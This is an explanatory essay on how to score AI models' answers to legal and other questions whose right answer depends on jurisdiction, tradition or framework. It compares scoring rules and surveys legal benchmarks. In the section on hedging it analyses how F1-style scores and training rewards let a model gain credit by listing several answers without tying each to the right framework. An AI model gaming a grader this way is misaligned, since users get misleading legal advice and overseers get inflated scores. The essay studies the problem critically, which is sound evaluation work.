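# Scoring correctness when the right answer depends on jurisdiction, tradition or framework

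## Questions whose right answer depends on whose rules apply

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions about leases, tax returns, religious fasts and medical treatment. Developers and researchers measure how often the replies are correct by comparing them with answers that experts have settled beforehand. This works well when a question has a single right answer, but in law, tax, religious practice and the professions, the right answer to many questions depends on which legal system, religious school or professional standard applies, and the person asking often doesn't say.

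*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' legal reasoning, gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the minor's guardian approves it afterwards. In California, the contract is valid, but the minor may cancel it. In Germany, the minor's legal representative, usually both parents, must consent beforehand or approve afterwards.

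Suppose the parents find out and do nothing. Under sections 107 and 108 of the German Civil Code (available in English in the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's law database), the contract takes effect only if they approve it. If the seller asks them to decide and they don't reply within two weeks, they are treated as having refused. In California, the parents' silence doesn't affect the contract. The teenager has a contract but can "disaffirm" it, meaning cancel it and get the money back, until turning 18 and for a reasonable time afterwards. That rule appears in *V.R. v. Roblox Corporation* (2023), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

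A little notation helps to keep things apart. Let q be a question together with the facts of the case. Let f be a framework, the body of rules against which someone judges the answer: a country's law, a school of Islamic law, an accounting standard. The correct answer is a function of both, g(q, f). For the membership,

- g(q, China) = valid if the guardian ratifies it
- g(q, California) = valid, but the minor may cancel it
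- g(q, Germany) = valid if the legal representative consents or approves

The function g needs both a question q and a framework f to give an answer. A question is framework-dependent if there are at least two frameworks, f₁ and f₂, for which g(q, f₁) ≠ g(q, f₂) on the same facts. Many legal questions are not framework-dependent. For example, whether a cashier may pocket the day's takings has the same answer in Beijing, Berlin and Sacramento. A test builder therefore can't tell from the subject alone whether a question is framework-dependent.

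Where the user lives doesn't automatically determine f, either. Edelman points out in *Refunds for Minors, Parents, and Guardians for Purchases of Facebook Credits* that the terms of use Facebook once applied to its virtual currency put every purchase under California law. A teenager in Ohio who bought credits could therefore argue that California's rules on minors applied. Courts have their own rules for choosing between competing laws and don't honour every choice-of-law clause, so finding f can take legal work.

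### Four reasons why answers vary

Two competent lawyers can give different answers about the membership because they have different countries in mind. They can also differ for three other reasons, which would remain even if the question named the country.

The law of a single place may be unsettled. California lawyers distinguish a voidable contract, which stands until the minor cancels it, from a void one, which never existed. Under section 6701(c) of the state's Family Code, minors can't make contracts about personal property that is not in their "immediate possession or control". It may be unclear whether this covers things bought online. *Minors' Suit Over Facebook Credits Survives in Part* (Balasubramani, 2012) describes a case in which one boy had his mother's permission to spend $20 on a game but ran up several hundred dollars in charges, and another child charged more than $1,000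 to a parent's debit card. The federal trial judge thought the purchases might be void because the money had not been in the children's possession.

Appeals judges have since been less receptive to arguments of this kind. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook, Inc* (2015), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat minors' consent to Facebook's terms of service as void under the same section. In the Roblox case, a boy argued that his purchases of the game's currency were void because the company could revoke his licence to use it. The Ninth Circuit rejected that too, partly because accepting it would stop minors from buying most software. The Roblox decision doesn't quite contradict the trial judge's ruling, because the trial judge looked at whose money it was and the Roblox panel looked at who controlled the licence. The Roblox decision is also not a binding precedent, and California's supreme court has final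 authority on California law. A careful lawyer could therefore defend more than one answer about a purchase on a parent's card, so g(q, f) returns a set of defensible answers here even though everyone agrees on f.

Rules also change over time. China's present Civil Code took effect in 2021, when two earlier general civil statutes lapsed, according to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law. The age at which a Chinese child can make a contract subject to a guardian's approval had already dropped from ten to eight in 2017. A guardian's approval could therefore make a nine-year-old's purchase valid in 2018 but not in 2016. Strictly speaking, then, f needs a date. Graders can miss such changes as easily as models can. The English version of the German Civil Code on Gesetze im Internet, the German government's law site, includes amendments up to August 2021 and carries a notice that translations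 may lag behind the German text.

Finally, the question may leave out a fact that the rules depend on, and the facts that matter differ by country. Under the Chinese code (China Justice Observer, 2020), a 16-year-old who lives mainly on their own wages counts as an adult for making contracts and needs nobody's ratification. In Germany, the contract is valid from the start if the minor has paid with money that the parents gave them for that purpose or to spend freely. European Consumer Centre Germany's *Contracts with minors* adds that the pocket money must have covered the full price, so a twelve-month membership with eleven payments left doesn't qualify. In California, a minor can't cancel some contracts for necessities. FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code* lists the conditions: the contract is for things needed to support the minor or the minor's family, at a reasonable price; the seller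 has actually supplied them; and the minor isn't in the care of a parent or guardian able to provide them. A room for a teenager living alone might qualify, but a gaming membership is very unlikely to.

"A 16-year-old buys a paid online membership" includes none of these details, so it raises several questions at once. Anyone who answers it without an "if" or a "may" has assumed the missing details without saying so.

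The fix depends on which of these causes applies. If frameworks differ, the test builder can name one in the question. If the point is unsettled, the builder should accept several answers or drop the question. If the answer changes over time, the question needs a date, and if facts are missing, the question has to include them.

### Fixed rules and wrong answers

Even when the right answer depends on whose rules apply, an answer can be wrong. The correct time depends on the time zone, for example, but a clock in Berlin is wrong if it doesn't show Berlin time.

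Under German law, a minor who buys something worth €700 for €400 needs parental consent. Consent isn't necessary for a transaction that brings the minor only a legal benefit, but the European Consumer Centre Germany explains that this purchase doesn't qualify. The minor owes €400, and owing money is a legal disadvantage however good the bargain. A model that answers that no consent is needed is wrong, even if other countries have other rules, because g(q, f) has a definite value once f is German law.

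Some answers are wrong whichever rules apply. For example, "The membership binds the teenager like any adult, and nobody can undo it" is false as a general statement in all three jurisdictions, so a grader can mark it down without knowing where the user is.

A person can state what a body of rules requires without living under it or believing in it. The philosopher Joseph Raz explained how in *The Authority of Law* (1979), using the example of a Catholic who is an expert in rabbinical law. An Orthodox Jewish friend who knows much less about it asks what to do, and the Catholic replies that the friend should do such and such. Both understand that the question and the reply are about what the friend should do from the point of view of rabbinical law, not all things considered. Raz called statements like this detached. A rabbi who used the same words would normally be making a committed statement,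 one that endorses the rule as well as reporting what it requires.

In a detached statement, the speaker talks as if the law were valid without endorsing it. Raz distinguished such statements from reports of what people believe, because a Catholic advising on rabbinical law may give a view on an obscure point that no practising Jew holds and still be right about the law. He also distinguished them from conditionals such as "if you accept rabbinical law, you should do this". Lawyers make detached statements for most of the working day. A tax adviser who thinks a levy is unjust can still tell a client, correctly and without hedging, that the client must pay it.

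A model has no citizenship or religion that would commit it to one set of rules, and on Raz's account it doesn't need either to answer correctly. Whoever marks the answer doesn't need to be committed to the rules either, so an atheist with the right training can check a ruling on fasting. Because a detached statement isn't a report of opinion, a poll can't determine the answer key. If most Californians believed that a teenager's contract needed a parent's signature, they would be wrong about California law.

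The account is harder to apply where the rules call for a value judgment. Under section 138 of the German code, a transaction that offends "common decency" is void. A grader in Chicago has to judge decency as a German court would, not by local standards. That takes more than the text of the section, and two outsiders may do it differently. Raz's example also assumes that the two friends both know which law they are talking about, so the Catholic doesn't have to name it. A user and a model often lack that shared understanding, as when a stranger types "do I need my parents' permission?" without saying which law they mean.

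### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a standard test for models. It has a set of questions, an answer key with a reference answer to each, and a rule for turning the comparison into a score. The builders collect or write the questions and settle the key, in law usually with the help of lawyers. They then put every question to the model, mark the replies and average the marks. If there are N questions, and the model's answer to question i is aᵢ and the key's is kᵢ, the simplest score is

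accuracy = (number of questions for which aᵢ = kᵢ) / N

A model that matches the answer key on 150 of 200 questions scores 75%. A short program can mark multiple-choice answers. When the model writes freely, a grader has to decide whether the reply means the same as the key. The grader may be a professional in the field or another language model.

This kind of simple key holds one answer per question. For a framework-dependent question, the builders must choose a framework fᵢ and record g(qᵢ, fᵢ), whether or not the question mentions fᵢ. Suppose they ask about the membership without naming a country and put "valid, but the minor may cancel" in the key. A model that correctly explains German law then gets zero, while a model that can answer only under California law gets full marks.

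### Whose framework counts

If a user in Sacramento asks about the membership, the model replies, "You can cancel and get your money back," and a lawyer in Berlin grades the reply, its truth seems to depend on whose rules apply. Philosophers of language have argued about such sentences, and their two main accounts imply different instructions for the grader.

On the contextualist account, the situation in which someone speaks fixes whatever the words leave open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* uses the stock example "I am hungry", which means that John is hungry when John says it and that Mary is hungry when Mary does. Similarly, "You can cancel", said in a conversation about a purchase in Sacramento, means that you can cancel under California law. That is still true when someone reads it in Berlin, so the grader's own legal system doesn't affect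 the mark.

In *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, John MacFarlane (2005) defends a relativist alternative, in which the same claim may be true or false depending on the situation of the person assessing it, and not only on that of the person who made it. Such claims include ones about taste, the future and what people know. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism*, whether "Galileo knows the earth revolves around the sun" is true depends on the standards of knowledge that apply in the context of the person judging the sentence.

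Writing g(q, f) doesn't commit anyone to a side in this. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Assessment Sensitivity*, a review of MacFarlane's later book, points out that adding a standard to the theory of truth doesn't by itself make a theorist a relativist; that depends on how the theorist uses the standard. A theorist can hold that truth depends on a standard and always take the standard from the speaker. MacFarlane calls this position non-indexical contextualism and doesn't count it as relativism. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, observes that it is fairly close to what ordinary people mean by "your truth" and "my truth". It allows two people with opposite verdicts on a matter of taste both to speak truly. Under this position, as under ordinary contextualism, the Berlin grader applies California law and gives the mark.

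Relativism is a poor fit for grading answers about contracts. Under it, the Berlin lawyer would apply German law and mark the reply wrong, a colleague in Sacramento would mark it right, and neither would be mistaken. The score would then depend on the graders as well as the model, so replacing the graders could change it even if the model's answers stayed the same. Agreement between graders would also partly reflect where they had trained. This may be tolerable for a test of whether jokes are funny. A German lawyer who reads sound advice to a family in Sacramento doesn't think the advice false, because it is about another country's law. The lawyer can either check it or pass it to someone who can.

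So contextualism seems the better guide here, with one correction. A model's reply involves two contexts, the user's and the model's, and the model may assume a framework that the user never intended. Under non-indexical contextualism, the standards of the reply's author decide whether it is true. A model that silently assumes German law and states it correctly would then have given a true answer, even to a user in Sacramento who asked about a purchase in California. That is far too generous, because the reply answers a different question from the one the user asked. Scoring should use the framework f that the user's question fixes.

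This can be hard for graders, especially in religious matters, where a grader may think the user's school is mistaken and not merely different. The grader must still give full marks to a ruling they would never follow, much as Raz's Catholic gives advice on rabbinical law. Sometimes the user's message names no place or school and gives no other clue. The contextualist then cannot work out f, so g(q, f) has no value for the grader to look up. A relativist grader would not have this problem, because the grader always has a framework of their own, but the user would have no reason to care about the resulting mark.

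## How to score an answer that is right in one place and wrong in another

Test builders have tried several rules for scoring answers to questions that don't state or imply a framework. The same answer can get full marks under one rule and zero under another.

An invented case brings out the differences. A user asks, "May I record a phone call without telling the other person?" The law allows this in country A and forbids it in countries B and C, so g(q, A) is yes, while g(q, B) and g(q, C) are both no. Of the people who ask, 60% live in A, 25% in B and 15% in C, but the question doesn't say where this user lives. Here are five possible replies:

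- "Yes."
- "In A, yes."
- "In A, yes. In B, no. In C, no."
- "Where do you live?"
- "In A, no. In B, yes. In C, no."

The last one, the swapped answer, has A and B the wrong way round.

Let the score s(a, f) be 1 if reply a gives the right answer to a user under framework f, and 0 otherwise. A user who gets a bare "yes" will assume it applies to them, and a user who gets a list will read the entry for their country.

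### Leaving the question out

The easiest option is to keep only the questions whose correct answer, g(q, f), is the same for every framework f. This removes the recording question from the test, so its five replies get no score.

Every question in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, had to have "a single, indisputable answer" (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Question writers couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask which city or which company. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first person's answer. The question was removed if the two answers differed or the second person thought the answer was open to dispute.

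Some ambiguous questions still got through. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer a sample of 1,000 questions, and estimated that around 3% of questions were faulty. One common fault was asking for the distance between two cities without saying whether to measure it by road or by air.

An error rate of 3% is low, and the policy makes sense for measuring plain factual knowledge. But the score doesn't cover the questions left out, and there may be many. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, had a language model sort the questions in four widely used tests. It labelled as underspecified 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 53% of those in FRAMES, whose questions take several steps to answer. These shares are rough, since the model got only 77% of an expert-checked sample right. A legal test built on SimpleQA's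 policy would keep the question about the cashier who pockets the day's takings but drop the one about the teenager's online membership.

Test builders also leave out such questions unintentionally. Zhang and Choi (2021) noticed this while collecting questions for *SituatedQA*, a test of answers that change with time and place. Older datasets had many questions whose answers depended on the date, because annotators gave the current answer. But annotators often rejected questions whose answers depended on the place, because they couldn't agree on which place to assume.

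### Fixing one framework in the key

A builder who keeps the question can pick one framework, f*, and write its answer into the key:

score = 1 if a = g(q, f*), and 0 otherwise

When f* = A, the key is "yes", so a bare "yes" and "In A, yes" both get full marks. The correct three-way answer also passes if the grader knows that the key is for A and reads only the answer's entry for A, but the swapped answer fails.

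A grader whose answer key is just "yes" may also fail the correct three-way answer. SimpleQA uses a ChatGPT model as its grader and tells it to mark a reply incorrect if it contradicts the key in any way, even with a hedge. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the key is Wout Weghorst, and "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is marked incorrect. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how models express uncertainty, uses separate grading instructions for single-answer and ambiguous questions, and it also treats several competing candidates as an error on the single-answer ones. That rule is reasonable for a question about a goalscorer, but it would fail the best of the five replies to the recording question.

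With f* = B, the bare "yes" would get 0, so the model has to guess which country the builder chose.

Two studies suggest that guesses of this kind change scores a lot. Huang and colleagues took the questions their classifier labelled underspecified, had a model rewrite them to add the missing details, and kept the answer keys unchanged. On questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, GPT-4o's score rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 38.8% to 50.0%. Scores rose on the other tests too, except that Gemini's fell slightly on TriviaQA. The rewriting model could see the correct answers, so these figures are an upper bound on how much clearer questions would raise scores.

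*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested the reverse, on systems that search the web and write long reports. Removing a limit on scope from the request lowered the share of the rubric that the reports covered. Citation precision didn't change significantly, even when the request was vague in every respect. As far as citations can show, the reports were as well supported as before but left out more of what the rubric's writer wanted.

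The obvious fix is to state the framework and keep a separate answer key for each one, as Zhang and Choi did for locations. They took questions from Natural Questions that named a location, removed the location, and asked crowdworkers for the answers in other places. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria. The model receives the question and a place, and it scores 1 if its answer matches the key for that place.

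They graded answers with a program that compared strings of text, so "July 5, 1945" didn't match "5 July 1945". Partly for this reason, the researchers themselves scored only 34% on a sample of the place questions. Grading by language model has largely removed that problem. Even with better grading, a question that includes "in A" tests only whether the model knows A's law. It doesn't show how the model answers the many users who never mention a country.

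### Accepting any answer that is right somewhere

A more generous builder gives the mark if the reply is right under at least one framework:

score = the largest value of s(a, f) over all f

Four of the five replies now get full marks. Even the swapped answer passes, because its entry for C is correct. A bare "no" would also pass, so when the answer to a yes/no question varies, a model fails only if it declines to answer.

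The rule is close to useless here as a measure of quality, but the gap between its score and a stricter one shows how often an answer that is wrong for the intended place is right for another. Given the question with no location, one of Zhang and Choi's systems matched the key for the intended place 6.1% of the time and the key for at least one of the recorded places 22.6% of the time, a gap of 16.5 points. After the researchers added the place to the question and trained the system on such examples, the figures were 26.5% and 32.3%, and the gap fell to 5.8 points.

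In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a newer model on questions with several meanings. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.1% when its replies were marked against one meaning picked at random, and 75.6% when they were marked against any acceptable meaning. They treat the higher figure as an upper bound that ignores ambiguity.

### Requiring every answer

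According to Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), earlier tests of general factual questions assumed that each question had one clear answer. Their test, *AmbigQA*, required models to give every plausible answer. Crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for all the plausible answers to 14,042 Google queries and found several for more than half of the queries in the development and test sets. For instance, the first Harry Potter film came out on 4 November 2001 at a premiere in London and on 16 November in ordinary cinemas.

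The strictest version of the rule gives a reply 1 if its set of answers exactly matches the set in the key, and 0 otherwise. For the recording question, the key is {yes, no}. The bare "yes" fails and the correct three-way answer passes, but the swapped answer also passes because it contains both a yes and a no. The swapped answer is right for the 15% of users in C and wrong for the other 85%.

Min and colleagues gave partial credit, using a standard measure called F1:

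precision = correct answers given / all answers given

recall = correct answers given / answers in the key

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The bare "yes" has a precision of 1, since everything in it is in the key, and a recall of ½, since it includes only one of the key's two answers. Its F1 is 0.67. The swapped answer has an F1 of 1, and so would "yes in some places, no in others", which doesn't name any country.

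In the full version of Min and colleagues' task, the model also rewrites the question for each answer, so that the reader can tell which answer goes with which meaning. The score multiplies the credit for each answer by the similarity between the model's rewritten question and the one in the key. One of their similarity measures compares only the words added to or removed from the original question. It is stricter than the answers-only score, but if the key adds "in A" and the model adds "in B", one of the two added words matches, so the model gets half the credit even though it named the wrong country.

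Developers have since turned the answers-only score into a training signal. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, trained models to search for evidence and list every answer it supports. They first had several models hunt for valid answers that existing keys had missed, and found some for 19% of about 50,000 training questions. In MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps, the share was 27.6%. During training, a reply in the correct format that contained at least one right answer then earned

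reward = 1 − 0.4 × (1 − F1)

The bare "yes" would score 0.87 and the swapped answer 1. This scoring method did little harm on the factual questions they used, where people mostly want a name or a date. It would be dangerous for training a model to give legal advice, because the reward doesn't depend on which country goes with which answer.

### Tying each answer to its framework

Under a binding rule, the reply has to attach the right conclusion to each framework:

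score = 1 if the reply states g(q, f) for every f, and 0 otherwise

Only the correct three-way answer passes. Scores under this rule can differ greatly from scores under the previous one. On *CrossLex*, the test of Chinese, Californian and German law, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 chose the right combination of conclusions for 98.1% of questions but matched every conclusion to its jurisdiction for only 43.7%.

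*ConditionalQA*, by Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021), supplied an early formula for scoring answers together with their conditions. Its questions concern British public policy. In one, Ann's husband has died and she asks whether she can get help with the funeral costs. The answer is yes if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, but it may be no if another close relative of the dead man is in work. A model reads the government's guidance and returns each possible answer with its conditions. If it gives m answers and the key has n, then

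score = γ × (1/n) × sum over matched answers of [answer correct] × F1(conditions)

Here [answer correct] is 1 or 0, and F1 compares the conditions the model lists with those in the key. The program tries every way of matching the model's answers to the key's and keeps the best. If the model gives m answers and the key has n, the factor γ is 1 when m ≤ n and e^(1 − m/n) when m > n, so γ is about 0.37 when the model gives twice as many answers as the key.

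The formula multiplies the two parts, so a right answer with entirely wrong conditions scores 0. Suppose the key for the recording question has three entries, one for each country. The bare "yes" scores 0 because it omits the condition. "In A, yes" scores 0.33, and so does the swapped answer, because its entry on C is correct. These last two shouldn't tie, since "In A, yes" is true but incomplete and helps 60% of users, while the swapped answer misleads 85%.

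The models of 2021 did badly on this test. On questions with conditional answers, the best of three systems scored 45.2% on the answers alone and 4.7% when the conditions also counted. People who tried a sample scored 74.7% and 48.3%. The systems got their best overall results by never giving conditions. About three quarters of the answerable questions had none, so a system lost more by adding false conditions than it gained by finding true ones. Even a sound binding formula can therefore favour a model that ignores binding if most questions in the test don't need it. Reporting scores for framework-dependent questions separately, as Sun and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

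Researchers still use the dataset; *KGCaRe* (2026), for example, tests a question-answering method on it. Newer work still pairs answers with conditions but doesn't always multiply their scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built *CondAmbigQA* from 200 ambiguous questions, each with a list of conditions, answers and sources. Asked who was king of England in 1688, a model should say James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it. Giving models the correct conditions helped a good deal. Qwen2.5, for example, scored 0.13 for its answers with no conditions, 0.30 when it worked out its own, and 0.39 with the correct ones supplied. But the benchmark scores the conditions, the answers, the sources and the number of answers separately. If a model names both periods and both kings but pairs them wrongly, a language model acting as judge may notice, but the formulas don't ensure that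 it will.

Another approach is to require replies to state each interpretation next to its answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trained models to do this and compared them with models trained to list answers alone. The paired format covered all the valid answers more often on one dataset and made little difference on the other. So asking for the pairing needn't reduce coverage, and it lets a grader check which answer goes with which interpretation.

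### Averaging over users

All the rules so far treat A, B and C alike, although four times as many users live in A as in C. A test can instead weight each framework by the share of users it applies to:

S = sum over f of p(f) × s(a, f)

For the bare "yes",

S = 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.60

The correct three-way answer gets 1, and the swapped answer gets 0.15, which is the share of users it serves.

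"In A, yes" also gets 0.60, the same as the bare "yes", because neither gives a right answer to anyone in B or C. Yet a user in B who reads "In A, yes" knows that their question hasn't been answered, while one who reads "yes" may record a call illegally. To score the two differently, the test has to give a wrong answer less than no answer. Wei and colleagues suggest such a rule for SimpleQA, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for none and a penalty for a wrong one. If the penalty is λ points, the bare "yes" scores 0.60 − 0.40λ, and "In A, yes" stays at 0.60. At λ = 1.5 the bare "yes" scores 0. At λ = 9, which Wei and colleagues use as an example, it scores −3.

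A clarifying question such as "Where do you live?" contains no answer, so it scores 0 if the test stops there. Baan and colleagues let the conversation continue. A second model plays a user with one particular meaning in mind and answers the question, and the grader marks the first model's next response. If the question is irrelevant, the simulated user replies "I don't know", so a model can't gain by asking it. Under this scoring, a model that asks and then answers correctly would get 1 with every simulated user, minus any deduction for the extra turn.

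The table gives the marks for all five replies, stopping after the first turn.

| Scoring rule | "Yes" | "In A, yes" | Correct three-way | "Where do you live?" | Swapped three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the question out | – | – | – | – | – |
| Key fixed at A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right anywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full set, exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full set, F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
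| Binding, all or nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Binding, partial credit | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average over users | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Average over users, λ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | −0.70 |

To compute S for free text, a grader needs a way to find s(a, f). *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives a language model the question, the reply and one stated interpretation, and asks it to mark the reply from 0 to 10 under that interpretation alone. Running this judge once for each framework and weighting the results would give S. The instructions need some care, though, because the judge also has to check that the reply includes nothing irrelevant. The entries for B and C are arguably irrelevant to a user in A, so the correct three-way answer could lose marks for being complete.

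*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) has a neater solution, in which a simulated user with one interpretation in mind reads the whole reply and writes down the answer they take from it. A test can then mark that answer. A simulated user in A who read the swapped answer would write "no" and be wrong, so the score would reflect the binding error without a separate rule.

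The weights are harder to settle. Few test builders know where a model's users live, and even fewer know which school of law they follow. Baan and colleagues marked against one meaning picked at random, which on average gives every meaning the same weight. The bare "yes" gets 0.33 under equal weights. It would get 0.10 if the weights matched where users live, with 80% in B and 10% in each of the others. A published S is therefore hard to interpret without its weights.

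An average can also hide poor results for small groups. One of Zhang and Choi's systems, which answered from memory after extra training, scored 16.8% overall, but 21.5% for common places and 11.7% for rare ones. Reporting s(a, f) for each framework beside the average requires no extra grading, since the grader has already worked it out.

### Hedging to gain score

The main objection to crediting several answers is that it rewards hedging. A model that can't state the law correctly may still get credit for answering "yes in some places, no in others."

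The objection is correct under F1, which rewards hedging with two answers whenever the second is more than half as likely as the first. Suppose a question has a single right answer, such as whether a cashier may pocket the takings, and a model assigns 60% probability to one answer and 40% to the other. Giving only the likelier answer has an expected score of 0.60. Giving both has a precision of ½ and a recall of 1, so it always scores 0.67. The A²Search reward favors hedging even more. Giving only the likelier answer scores 0.64 on average, including the small reward for a wrong answer in the right format, while giving both scores 0.87.

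F1 penalises surplus answers, as Zhang and colleagues say, but the penalty is too small for an unsure model. The larger of their two models gave an average of 1.51 answers per question, so it was far from listing every possible answer, but it may have added some surplus ones.

ConditionalQA's factor γ penalizes extra answers much more heavily. Giving two answers when the key has one scores 0.37, less than the expected 0.60 from giving only the more likely one. With two candidates, adding the less likely one never raises the expected score.

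Binding limits hedging in another way, because the model has to give a separate answer for each framework. Suppose it guesses yes or no with equal probability on whether recording calls is legal in each of the three countries. Six of the eight possible results contain both a yes and a no, so it passes the unordered set match 75% of the time. Only one of the eight has all three countries right, so it passes the binding rule 12.5% of the time. An empty condition such as "yes, if your local law allows it" also fails, because although it is true everywhere, it matches no entry in a key that lists A, B and C.

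The danger is greatest where graders reward the form of a reply without checking its content. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models hold back when they should. On an underspecified question, it counts a reply as appropriate if the reply asks for clarification or sets out several perspectives, but not if it gives a single answer without any caveat. That is a fair way to test whether a model has noticed that information is missing, but the swapped answer would pass as easily as the correct one.

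Models don't seem to hedge in this way much at present. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) looked at 471 answers to questions that lacked a necessary detail. The model stated its assumption or noted that something was missing in only 27 of them (5.7%), and 52% of the answers were wrong. Ordinary hedging words were little use as a warning, because wrong answers contained them about as often whether or not the question had left something out. "Probably yes" is also no better than "yes" for a user in B. But training a model on an answers-only F1 would reward it for hedging in this way more often.

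Binding does not stop a model from padding an answer with correct entries for countries where hardly anyone asking lives, which can bury the entry the user needs. The usual remedy is to penalize length. In *Steerable Clarification Policies*, for example, the reward takes account of the number of words in the final answer as well as the number of clarifying questions.

Penalizing length also has a drawback, because the smallest groups of users are the first to lose their answer. Suppose a reply loses d points for each country it covers. The correct three-way answer then scores 1 − 3d, an answer for A and B alone scores 0.85 − 2d, and "In A, yes" scores 0.60 − d. An entry is worth including only if the share of users it serves is greater than d. The best reply therefore leaves out C once d passes 0.15, and leaves out B as well once d passes 0.25. A tester who wants users in C to get an answer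 has to keep d below 0.15.

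## Legal tests that name the jurisdiction

A legal test is easier to score if its builder says whose law applies, and most builders do this by covering only one country. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of legal benchmarks, lists the country each one covers: the United States for LegalBench, China for LawBench, South Korea for LBOX OPEN and Switzerland for SCALE. A few benchmarks cover several countries, but usually with different questions for each, so a model can do well without having to tell one country's rule from another's.

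### One country at a time

*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of American legal tasks, sorts legal reasoning into six types, including spotting the legal issue in a set of facts, recalling the rule that governs it and working out the result. Its prototype, *LegalBench* (2022), also dealt with American law. Both versions note that the relevant rule in California may differ from the one in New York, so naming only the country can be too vague. California, for example, refuses to enforce most clauses that stop an employee from joining a competitor, while many other states enforce reasonable ones.

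American bar exams, which lawyers must pass before they can practise, have the same problem because many states share the same papers. The examiners solve it by telling candidates which law to apply. The National Conference of Bar Examiners' *Instructions for taking MEE* (2017), which cover the essay paper, require candidates in states that use the Uniform Bar Examination to answer according to "generally accepted fundamental legal principles". Candidates elsewhere must do the same unless their state has told them to use local law. H2O's *Tanaka Criminal Law Casebook* quotes a similar rule for the multiple-choice paper, with an exception for questions that specify otherwise.

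This gives the examiners a single framework f, although no state has enacted it. A candidate who accurately states a rule unique to California could lose marks. Anyone who reuses the questions to test models also has to copy the instruction, because the questions alone don't show whether the answer key follows the common rule or a particular state's. A high score shows only that the model can answer correctly under the common rule, which is little help to a tenant in a state with a different one.

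In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts each for damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements. They designed the facts so that the outcome depended on the legal rule, then paired them with the rule most states follow, a minority rule or a hypothetical one. A model can't have memorised many answers under a hypothetical rule, so it has to apply the rule. Doyle and Tucker concluded that benchmarks built on common legal materials probably overstate how well models reason.

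In law school exams, the course determines which law applies. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,537 questions in German and English, drawn from 340 exams that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023. It labels each question as Swiss, international or generic, and its prompt gives the model the course title. A title like *International Sales Law* narrows down the applicable law well, but *Steuerrecht* ("tax law") could equally belong to an exam in Vienna or Berlin, so a title like that needs the country beside it.

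Models did worse on the Swiss questions than on the others, in both essays and multiple choice. That may be because they know less about a small country's law. But many of the Swiss questions were in German, and the English questions weren't translations of them, so the results don't show whether the law or the language lowered the scores.

The number of options also affected scores. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% with 4 options and 35.6% with 32. Random guessing would score 25% with 4 options and about 3% with 32, which explains only part of the drop.

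The Japanese bar exam gives more precise instructions than the American one. It may tell candidates what to judge a statement by, such as the gist of the Supreme Court's precedents. *JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) splits ten years of the exam's multiple-choice questions into 3,464 statements for models to mark true or false, and keeps any such instruction with the statement. Without it, a model might judge by the constitution's text alone and reach a different answer.

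They also recorded the year of each exam, but their prompt doesn't include it. Japan lowered the age of adulthood from 20 to 18 in 2022, so a statement about a 19-year-old's contract could be true for the 2016 exam but false today.

*JBE-QA* also shows how a formatting rule can distort a score. The models had to reply with only a 1 or a 0, and the scoring program treated any other reply as a 0, meaning "false". Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually added an explanation and followed the format for only 2.7% of the statements. Its F1 score was 0.055. With four worked examples in the prompt, it always followed the format, and its F1 rose to 0.751.

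The real exam is harder than judging statements separately, because a correct answer depends on judging all the statements in a question together. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) therefore keeps the questions whole and uses the exam's own points. If a candidate judges each of three statements correctly 80% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the candidate gets all three right only 51% of the time. Splitting up the questions can raise the score from 51% to 80% with no change in legal knowledge.

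*CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats the date as part of the framework. It covers all 306 of China's national statutes in 424 dated versions, divided into 64,849 entries down to the subparagraph. In one task, the model has to find a provision's number in a given version of the law, and in the other it has to recite the text from the number. The best of ten models, Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time. On average, accuracy fell by about two-thirds when models also had to name the right paragraph. Even leading GPT models often cited provisions that had been repealed or had never existed.

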